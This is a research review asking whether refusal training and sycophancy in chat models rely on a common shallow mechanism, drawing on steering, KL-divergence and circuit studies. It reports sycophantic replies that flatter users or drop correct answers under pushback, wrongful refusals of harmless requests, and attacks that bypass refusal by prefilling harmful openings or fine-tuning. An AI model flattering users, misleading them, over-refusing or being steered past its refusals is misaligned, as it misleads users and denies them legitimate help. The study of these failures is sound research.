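# Do refusal training and sycophancy share a common shallow mechanism?

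## Refusal, sycophancy and what a shared shallow mechanism would be

Refusal and sycophancy are behaviours of chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Refusal means declining a request, here mainly a harmful one. Sycophancy means favouring what pleases the user over accuracy or independent judgement. Developers train models to refuse and try to train sycophancy out of them. One hypothesis is that both behaviours nevertheless depend on the same shallow adjustment, which developers make after the model has learned most of what it knows.

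When a user asks for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house, a good reply declines and may offer lawful help instead, such as advice for a person who has lost their own keys. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses this request as an example, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, begins its answer with "I cannot fulfill your request."

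Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. A good reply politely gives the answer as 6. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a bad reply, which calls the user brilliant and gives 5. That reply combines false agreement with flattery, but either can occur alone. For example, a model could call the user brilliant and still answer 6.

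### How a model comes to refuse and to flatter

Every chat model begins as a base model. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. A token is a word or part of a word. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of similar questions.

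Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that developers have selected for a range of prompts. In preference training, it is then trained on judgements of which of two answers is better. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a preference model to those judgements so that it can score any answer, then train the chat model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate scoring model. Some developers add more stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

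Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests. They include refusals among the example responses, and in preference training an answer that declines to help with a crime should beat one that helps. Sycophancy, by contrast, is unintended. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways, and suggests that human preferences are the cause. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences rewards agreement. Researchers disagree about whether this or an earlier stage of training is responsible. The difference in origin makes a common mechanism somewhat less plausible, though a single change to a model can have both an intended effect and an unintended one.

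### The kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues define false agreement using the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*. Agreement is false when y = c but c ≠ y*, and genuine when all three are equal. They count a case only if the model gives y* in reply to a neutral question, because a model that lacks the answer may repeat the user's error for that reason alone.

Giving in to pushback takes more than one turn. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user objects and asks whether it is sure, the model apologises and switches to India. SycEval, one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues use, calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one after an objection regressive sycophancy, and a switch from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. Only the regressive kind is clearly an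 error.

Opinion matching can occur even when a question has no correct answer. In a common test, the user gives a short biography and some core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is the share of replies that take the user's side. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the related term "perspective sycophancy" for responses that excessively mirror the user's viewpoint.

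Praise can be open flattery, as in the arithmetic example, or biased feedback on someone's work. Sharma and colleagues asked models to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. They sometimes added that the user liked the piece or had written it, to test whether this alone made the comments more positive.

Social validation is the broadest of these behaviours. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person hopes to maintain in company. In one example, a user left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o commended the user's intention to clean up, while the human answer was that people should take their rubbish home. A model can also validate users while disagreeing with them.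 In an example from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a user confesses that they may have done something wrong, and the model replies that their actions made sense, which contradicts the user's stated belief but is what they hoped to hear.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a response is sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces the answer's accuracy, scrutiny of premises or independence. By this definition, warmth and agreement with a user who is right are not sycophantic in themselves. Sympathy for a distressed user, for example, follows a cue but need not make the answer worse.

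*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts. Almost all agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours qualify. Of the 70 papers it reviewed, 44 dealt with models that drop a correct answer in favour of a user's error, and only a few with subtler deference to the user as a person. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic of the models SycEval covers, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social sycophancy. A claim that refusal and sycophancy share a mechanism therefore has to specify the kind of sycophancy, especially since steering experiments have separated some of the kinds inside models.

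### Directions, steering and circuits

Most chat models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

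A direction is a vector of length one in this space that researchers treat as representing a single property or behaviour. The simplest way to find one is a difference in means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations (the values in the residual stream) on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose the space had two dimensions instead of thousands, with a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 2). The difference would be (4, 0), and dividing it by its length of 4 would give the unit direction r = (1, 0).

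Any activation h has a coordinate along r, the dot product h · r. For h = (3, 4) it is 3. Ablation removes that part of the activation:

h′ = h − (h · r) r = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

Everything at right angles to r stays unchanged. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. A positive α should bring out the behaviour and a negative one suppress it.

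Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For unit vectors it equals the dot product, so it also gives the change in the coordinate along one direction per unit step along the other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between the refusal direction and a direction for a compliant persona, which is related to sycophancy but not the same. Steering by 10 along such a direction changes the refusal coordinate by 10 × (−0.18) = −1.8. In the two-dimensional example, h would move from (3, 4) to roughly (1.2, 13.8), so nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the refusal direction. A cosine of −0.18 corresponds to an angle of about 100 degrees, which is close to a right angle but still well beyond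 chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude around 1/√4096, or 0.016.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, treats a low cosine between two directions as evidence of geometric separation but not of distinct mechanisms downstream. Later layers transform the residual stream in ways that simple geometry does not capture, so two orthogonal directions may have the same effect on the output. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) points out a limit of steering experiments, which is that a direction that changes a behaviour when researchers push along it is not necessarily one the model uses to produce that behaviour unaided. The refusal and sycophancy directions also come from different kinds of contrast. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in subject as well as in whether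 the model refuses, whereas a sycophancy direction usually comes from two contrasting answers to the same question.

A difference in means gives one direction for one contrast, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is intended to give a whole dictionary of directions. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features out of many, each with its own direction. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) uses SAEs on the Qwen3.5 models. At each token, the SAE for the 2B model represents a vector of 2,048 numbers using at most 50 of its 32,768 features. Researchers can then look for features that are more active on sycophantic answers than on independent ones, and use those to steer the model.

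A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour under a stated test. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu take the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks (the two kinds of unit within a layer) as nodes, and the contributions that pass between them as edges. They then compare a clean run, which shows the behaviour, with a corrupted run, which lacks it. If m is some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, a circuit's faithfulness is

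F = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)],

where "circuit only" means clean values on the circuit's edges and corrupted values everywhere else. If m is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and 4 with the circuit only, F is 9/10. The usual threshold for calling a circuit faithful is 85%. A companion test corrupts the circuit, leaves the rest clean and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Another corruption or another measure can pick out another circuit, so a comparison between the circuits for refusal and sycophancy is only as good as the match between the two tests.

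### Three senses of shallow

Researchers call a behaviour shallow for at least three different reasons, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Qi and colleagues call post-training shallow if it changes next-token probabilities mainly at the very start of a response, and they call the refusal case shallow safety alignment. The test gives a chat model and its base model the same prompt and partial answer, then measures how far their predictions differ at the first token, the tenth and the hundredth. If the gap closes after a handful of tokens, the token depth is small. This measure suits refusal, where an opening like "I cannot" strongly influences what comes next. It suits sycophantic replies that open with "You're right, I apologise" about as well. It is a less natural measure of sycophancy that validates the user by leaving things out, because such replies have no telltale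 opening.

A behaviour can also be shallow because it depends on few dimensions or components. A mechanism that uses a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would be about as shallow as possible in this sense, and the best-known candidate is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. A circuit that uses less than one per cent of the available edges would also count. This kind of shallowness does not depend on position in the response, since a single direction may affect every token of a long answer.

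The remaining sense concerns how little post-training adds to what pretraining has built. This idea is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later learns mainly which format to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis precise. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the weights θ of a pretrained model. Adaptation is superficial if C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. The program with access to θ may fine-tune the model on a few examples, alter a few weights or supply a prompt, and any examples, weights or prompt it contains count towards its length. No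 one can compute the shortest length, so researchers can only bound it from above by finding short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no principled line between a short program and a long one.

The measure has been applied to mathematics, translation and instruction following. Here, it would be the number of bits needed to make a base model refuse or flatter the way its chat version does.

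A mechanism could be shallow in one sense but not in another. For example, pretraining might build a large, complex system for predicting what a listener would like to hear, and post-training might only make the model more likely to use it. The change would be small, but the circuit would be broad and might affect the whole response. Conversely, long post-training on a lot of data might produce a single dominant direction.

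### Three versions of the hypothesis

"A shared shallow mechanism" can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last. The weakest is that refusal and sycophancy are both shallow in all these senses, which could be true even if they had nothing to do with each other. The second is that they are built alike, and the third is that they use the same parts of the model.

On version (a), post-training makes one shallow change to the base model, and this change produces both refusal and sycophancy. A model that has learned an assistant's manner uses set phrases both to decline requests and to defer to users, and both habits would come from that change. Undoing it should therefore make the model refuse less and flatter less.

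On version (b), the model has one axis of accommodating the user, with refusal toward one end and sycophancy toward the other. Wang and colleagues explain the reasoning. A harmful request, like a false claim, sets the user's wishes against independent judgement, and the user may add that a truly helpful assistant would trust them. Some harmful compliance may then come from too much accommodation and not only from a gap in the refusal examples. If so, a less sycophantic model should refuse more. This benefit might appear only when the user applies pressure, so Wang and colleagues measure direct refusal, on plain harmful requests, separately from pressure refusal, on the same requests with praise, trust or disappointment added to win compliance. They also raise the main objection, which is that resisting flattery is a different task from recognising harm. A model that fails to recognise a request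 as harmful would comply even without any eagerness to please. Showing that a model recognises the harm and complies anyway to please the user would require an independent measure of recognition.

Under version (c), the weakest claim, refusal and sycophancy have a similar design. Each is a thin control that acts on abilities from pretraining, but the two controls are separate, so changing one need not change the other.

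| | (a) One thin layer | (b) One axis of accommodation | (c) Similar design, different parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of weakening one behaviour | The other weakens too | The other grows stronger | The other stays about the same |
| Training causes | The same stage and data produce both | Training that rewards pleasing the user raises sycophancy and lowers refusal | Each has its own source, and data for one leaves the other alone |
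| Geometry | Directions overlap, with a clearly positive cosine | Directions oppose each other, with a cosine near −1 | Each behaviour has its own direction, with a cosine near 0 |
| Circuits | Large overlap; removing the common part disables both | Large overlap, with opposite effects on the two behaviours | Two compact circuits with little in common beyond general-purpose parts |

If an intervention reduces sycophancy, a fall in refusal favours version (a) and a rise favours version (b). Vennemeyer and colleagues use the same logic within sycophancy, reasoning that if one mechanism underlies several behaviours, disturbing it should change them all. However, a strong push in almost any direction can garble a model's output and reduce both behaviours, so the comparison needs random directions as a control and a check that the answers still make sense.

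Interaction is harder to rule out. Zhong and Li ask whether a compliant persona and refusal are one mechanism or two that affect each other. A model might compute a refusal normally, and a separate process might then block it before it reaches the output. Changing that process would change refusal, much as (b) predicts, even though the two mechanisms have different parts. They test this by suppressing refusal through the persona and then adding the refusal direction back at various layers. If there were one mechanism, refusal should return. If refusal returns when the direction is added at late layers but not at early ones, something between those layers is interfering.

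Version (c) could also be false, because it requires sycophancy to be as shallow as refusal. If one behaviour turned out to be compact and the other spread through much of the model, the two would not be similar even in design.

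## How far into a response each behaviour is decided

Researchers have measured token depth directly for refusal, beginning with the 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues introduced the term "shallow safety alignment". They studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are available as both base and chat models. The evidence on sycophancy is more recent and less direct.

### Refusal and the opening words

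These chat models nearly always refuse in the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of such phrases alone, Qi and colleagues placed them at the start of a base model's reply and let the model continue. Without a phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With only "I apologize", both fell to about 14%.

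These base models had no safety training, so they must have learned in pretraining that an opening refusal is rarely followed by help. Post-training could therefore make a model appear safe just by making a few opening phrases more likely.

To see whether chat models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base models token by token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a harmful instruction x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

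D_k = Σ_v π_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [π_chat(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)],

where y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, v runs over all possible next tokens, and π is the probability that each model gives to v. Suppose only two tokens were possible. If the chat model gave them 0.98 and 0.02 where the base model gave 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence would be about 1.48. With 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.5 and 0.5, it would be only 0.02.

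The test used harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. In both model families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. The chat models were very unlikely to begin such an answer, but once it was under way, they predicted the rest much as the base models did.

A refusal of this kind fails when something gets the reply past its opening, and several families of attack rely on this. When a reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none normally. With 40 tokens the figure was 57.0%, so most of the increase comes from the first five. Even after 40 tokens, the model did not go on to give harmful content in over 40% of cases, so some of its safety training affects more than the opening.

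### Two remedies

The first remedy trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They also trained on harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, starting the response with five tokens of a harmful answer led to harmful content in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions. Its win rate on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

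The second remedy protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, which can otherwise strip out refusal within a few steps. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the training answers. The modified loss multiplies that push at position t by

w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t),

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original chat model. At the start ρ_t is 1, so w_t is 1 and nothing changes. Suppose a token has become ten times as likely. With β_t = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w_t is 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning there nearly stops. With β_t = 0.1, the value after the fifth token, w_t is still 0.89. (The first token has a β of 0.5.)

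Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% with the ordinary loss, but only to 4.6% with the modified loss, which limits changes at a handful of positions. For the Gemma model, the rates after fine-tuning were 81.6% and 1.9%. Both models could still learn harmless tasks with the modified loss, though Llama's accuracy after training on school mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary loss. Limiting changes at so few positions preserved most of the refusals, which is good evidence that refusal in these models depends on those positions.

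### Why refusal training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people do not write example answers that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own answers, and once those answers reliably open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a second explanation, which applies even to the text of an ordinary refusal. Training on a token changes the base model little if the model already predicts that token with confidence. They show that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position (how strongly a small change in the weights can alter them) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant.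 For ε = 0.02 the limit is a fifth of C. In the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rises steeply after the first few positions, then levels off at around 0.5. At that value the limit is C itself, which rules out very little, so the measurements support the general idea better than they support the theorem.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions where the harmfulness of a response is decided and vanishes beyond them. On this account, refusal training is shallow because the first words of a reply usually settle whether it will be harmful. If the argument carries over to sycophancy, training would affect a reply up to the point where its verdict is settled, which could be well past the opening in a long review of a user's essay.

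A model can also learn to refuse without a stock phrase. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on a few hundred safety examples, and in one version they deleted the statement of refusal and kept only the reasons for it. The resulting Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models complied with 2% to 6% of harmful requests, about the same as or slightly more than models trained on ordinary refusals. They were also much better at answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On one benchmark of such requests, Llama's rate of helpful answers rose from 39% to 71%. These results show that training on the stock phrase encourages a model to react to alarming words. They don't settle how many tokens deep refusal goes, because an explanation of why something is dangerous may still depend on its first few tokens.

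### Refusal in models that reason first

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal can begin before the first words of the answer. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. In all four models they studied, fixing the chain made answers vary less between refusal and compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

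They then picked prompts for which the chain of thought affected whether the model refused, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome emerged gradually. Token depth thus varies with how a model learned to reason, although we cannot tell what is typical from prompts chosen this way.

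Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of the written reasoning from those of the activations. They took 100 harmful requests that the same distilled Llama model normally refuses, steered the model away from refusal using a difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions, and varied what happened to its chain of thought.

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Requests the model complied with |
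|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

Steering failed more often with the original reasoning in place than with no reasoning, so the text helped maintain the refusal. In the last row, the text came from a steered run but the activations were not steered, and the model still complied about half the time. Both the text and the activations therefore contribute to the refusal. The experiment covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and does not identify which sentences in the reasoning matter.

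In reasoning models with poor safety scores, a refusal that seems settled early can still be lost at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the signal for refusal through the chain of thought using a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations. In these models, the signal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

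Developers can also choose where in a response the model decides. In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues had a model write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its decision in the last turn matched whether the conversation was known to be harmful or harmless. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally gave safe replies in 59.9% of multi-turn attacks, averaged over five benchmarks. The new format alone raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. But wrongful refusals of harmless requests also rose on one test, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

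The effect of this training on next-token probabilities was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Ma and colleagues measured it against the same chat model, with the same instructions, before reinforcement learning. Their curve therefore shows what the extra training added, whereas Qi and colleagues' curve shows the whole gap between a chat model and its base. Even so, safety training can evidently act outside the opening words of the reply. The effect moved with the decision to its new position and was still concentrated in a fairly short span.

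### Where sycophancy is settled

Sycophancy may be shallow too. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the answers in preference datasets short at various points and trained on what was left. They found that the signal distinguishing the preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens. If preference training teaches sycophancy, it may do so mostly through how answers begin. But they studied preferences in general and did not isolate sycophancy.

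The closest study of sycophancy itself is *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026), from a student workshop at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Duszenko and colleagues looked for the sentences in a chain of thought that commit a model to a user's mistake. They wrote five-turn conversations in which a user reveals some doubt or personal stake, then asks a multiple-choice science question and suggests a wrong answer. They kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the conversation. In one case, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami wrongly suggests tidal waves as an answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model favours the correct answer for four sentences, then mentions the village in the fifth and switches to tidal waves.

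To find such sentences, they let the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the first 20 completions were correct but only 4 of the second 20 were, the sentence lowered accuracy from 0.8 to 0.2. A fall of at least 0.5 makes the sentence a sycophantic anchor, and a rise of at least 0.5 makes it an anchor for correct reasoning. In the distilled Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic chains contained at least one strong anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones, so giving in tends to depend on a few pivotal sentences.

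Probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85% across four models, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network predicted how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the user's, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of up to 0.74. A linear regression, which uses a single direction in the activations, reached only 0.14 to 0.46, so at the layers tested, one direction captures just part of this preference.

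Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during generation and is not fixed by the prompt. In the distilled Llama model, a probe reached 55.1% at the end of the prompt and 72.9% at the anchor. The evidence is weaker in the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the probe already reached 68.3% at the end of the prompt and rose to 76.8%. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Although the buildup is gradual, the anchors come early, clustering in the first 5% to 15% of the reasoning, which is the first three sentences of a 20-sentence chain.

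This is the best available comparison with refusal, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used much the same resampling method and one of the same models. In the distilled Llama model, both refusal and false agreement are often decided within the first few sentences of the reasoning. This similarity supports version (c) of the hypothesis, that the two behaviours have a similar design. It is not evidence that they use the same parts, because an early sentence can steer almost any conclusion. The samples also differ, since one study selected prompts with unstable outcomes and the other put users' mistakes into emotional conversations.

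Early signs of sycophancy also appear in a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, tested whether the first 5% to 10% of a response predicts that the model will accept a false premise or abandon its side in a debate. Their probes did better than chance, and did best when training used sycophancy labels. Since the activations also reflect earlier turns of the conversation, some of the signal may come from how hard the user had been pushing.

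In ordinary replies, a sycophantic opening poorly predicts the final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, objected to their answers without giving a reason, let them reply freely and then recorded their final choice. OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. When it had to choose without replying first, it never changed its answer. Qwen3-4B almost never conceded in its opening words but still gave up 13.6% of its correct answers. A refusal phrase usually determines the rest of a base model's response, whereas these concessions are often just polite. However, the models chose their own openings here, so this experiment is not directly comparable to the one on refusal phrases.

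### Token depth and layer depth

"Early" and "late" can also refer to layers. Token depth counts positions along a response, while layer depth counts the steps of computation behind a single token (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). A refusal might be determined at the first token but take nearly all the model's layers to compute, making it shallow in tokens but deep in layers. KL divergence compares only the final probabilities, so it doesn't measure layer depth.

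Duszenko and colleagues treat position in the response and layer depth separately. In the distilled Llama model, the anchors come early in the reasoning, while the most accurate probe reads layer 28 of 32. The team searched only the last quarter of the layers, so the signal may well arise in an earlier one. Similarly, reports that a late-layer override produces sycophancy concern the computation behind one token and do not imply that the model becomes sycophantic late in its reply.

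### The missing test of sycophancy

No one appears to have published a per-token KL measurement for sycophancy or a test that forces a sycophantic opening on a base model. Both would be fairly easy to run on open models.

Giving in to pushback is the best case to begin with because there is a change between base and post-trained models to locate. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model families. They found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained checkpoint. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, however, so a small divergence between chat and base models on that kind of sycophancy might mean only that the chat model had inherited the habit.

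The forced-opening test would use questions that both the base and the chat model answer correctly. Researchers would object to the answer without giving a reason, then start the model's reply with a concession, a neutral phrase or a polite defence of the answer. If this sycophancy is shallow in the way refusal is, the base model should give in about as often as the chat model after a forced concession, and the chat model should mostly stop giving in after a forced defence. If the models keep most of their correct answers after a forced concession, the opening does not determine whether they give in.

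The KL test would use two replies to each objection, one that gives in and one that keeps the original answer, both written by another model. Chat and base models differ in style at the start of almost any reply, so a high divergence there would be weak evidence by itself. The test would therefore also place the same replies after a neutral request to check the answer, and subtract the divergence measured there. In reasoning models, the measurement should include the chain of thought. Flattery and social validation would need separate tests.

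Researchers could then test for a connection between the behaviours by training a model to return to the correct answer after a concession and checking whether it also becomes better at refusing after a harmful opening. If it did, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions did not produce the same improvement, this would suggest that the two behaviours share some way of recovering from a bad start. If refusal did not improve, each behaviour could still be shallow on its own.

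## What post-training adds to each behaviour

A base model whose reply starts with a refusal phrase usually goes on to refuse, so part of what refusal training needs is already in the base model. Researchers compare base models with checkpoints, which are copies saved later in training, to find out what each stage of post-training adds. A mathematical result about preference training helps interpret these comparisons by giving the condition under which training on a reward makes a behaviour more common.

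### How a reward changes a behaviour

The result comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They begin with the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and let r(y) be the reward for that response. RLHF looks for new probabilities π that maximise

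E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the optimisation. A large β means that the penalty counts for little. In practice the starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so it is not a base model in the sense used here. The best π has a simple form:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales.

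Now suppose the user has made a false claim. Let A(y) be 1 if the response agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it, and let E₀ be an average over the starting model's responses. After training, the rate of agreement is E₀[A·e^(βr)] / E₀[e^(βr)]. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the rate becomes

(E₀[A] + β·E₀[A·r]) / (1 + β·E₀[r]) ≈ E₀[A] + β·(E₀[A·r] − E₀[A]·E₀[r]).

The last bracket is the covariance between agreement and reward under the starting model. To a first approximation, then, agreement changes by β times this covariance. If a share p of the starting responses agree, the covariance equals

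p(1 − p)(r̄₁ − r̄₀),

where r̄₁ is the mean reward of the agreeing responses and r̄₀ that of the corrections. Weak optimisation therefore makes sycophancy more common if agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections do. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, and in that case training has little to amplify.

For example, suppose that 30% of responses agree, that each of them earns 0.5 more than any correction, and that β is 2. The approximation gives 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 51% agreement. The exact formula multiplies the initial 3-to-7 odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, which gives 54%.

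Shapira and colleagues apply this algebra to sycophancy, but it can also illustrate refusal. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, and that the reward for refusing is 3 higher than the reward for complying. With β still at 2, training multiplies the odds of 1 to 19 by e^6, or about 403, and refusal rises to about 96%. The first-order formula would give 34%, so it is too inaccurate for a reward difference this large. The rewards are invented, but they show how the same rule can make one behaviour moderately more common and turn another from rare to nearly universal.

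One training rule can thus produce both behaviours without any shared parts inside the model. The formula applies to one prompt at a time and contains no weights or activations, so a network could make the two changes with the same components or entirely different ones. If refusal and sycophancy both rise during the same stage of training, that is equally consistent with version (a) of the hypothesis, in which a single change produces both, and version (c), in which they have separate mechanisms.

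The examples are also shallow in the sense of the superficial alignment hypothesis. In the refusal example, all refusals earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The model refuses far more often, but the proportions of different refusals stay the same. Real rewards also favour some refusals over others, so real training changes these proportions too.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose that 99% of agreeing responses receive a reward of 0 and 1% receive 5, while every correction receives 0.1. Corrections have the higher mean reward, so with β at 0.1 agreement falls very slightly from 30%. With β at 2, the few responses that receive 5 gain so much probability that agreement rises to 99%. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on the average of e^(βr) for each type of response, which is heavily influenced by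 the highest rewards.

### How biased judgements create the reward gap

The usual way to turn preference judgements into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₀ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)).

The difference in reward is the log-odds of the preference, log[P/(1 − P)]. A gap of 0.5 means a preference of 62%, so in the example above, it would be enough for judges to choose the agreeing answer 62 times out of 100 to raise agreement from 30% to 54%. The gap of 3 in the refusal example means a preference of 95%.

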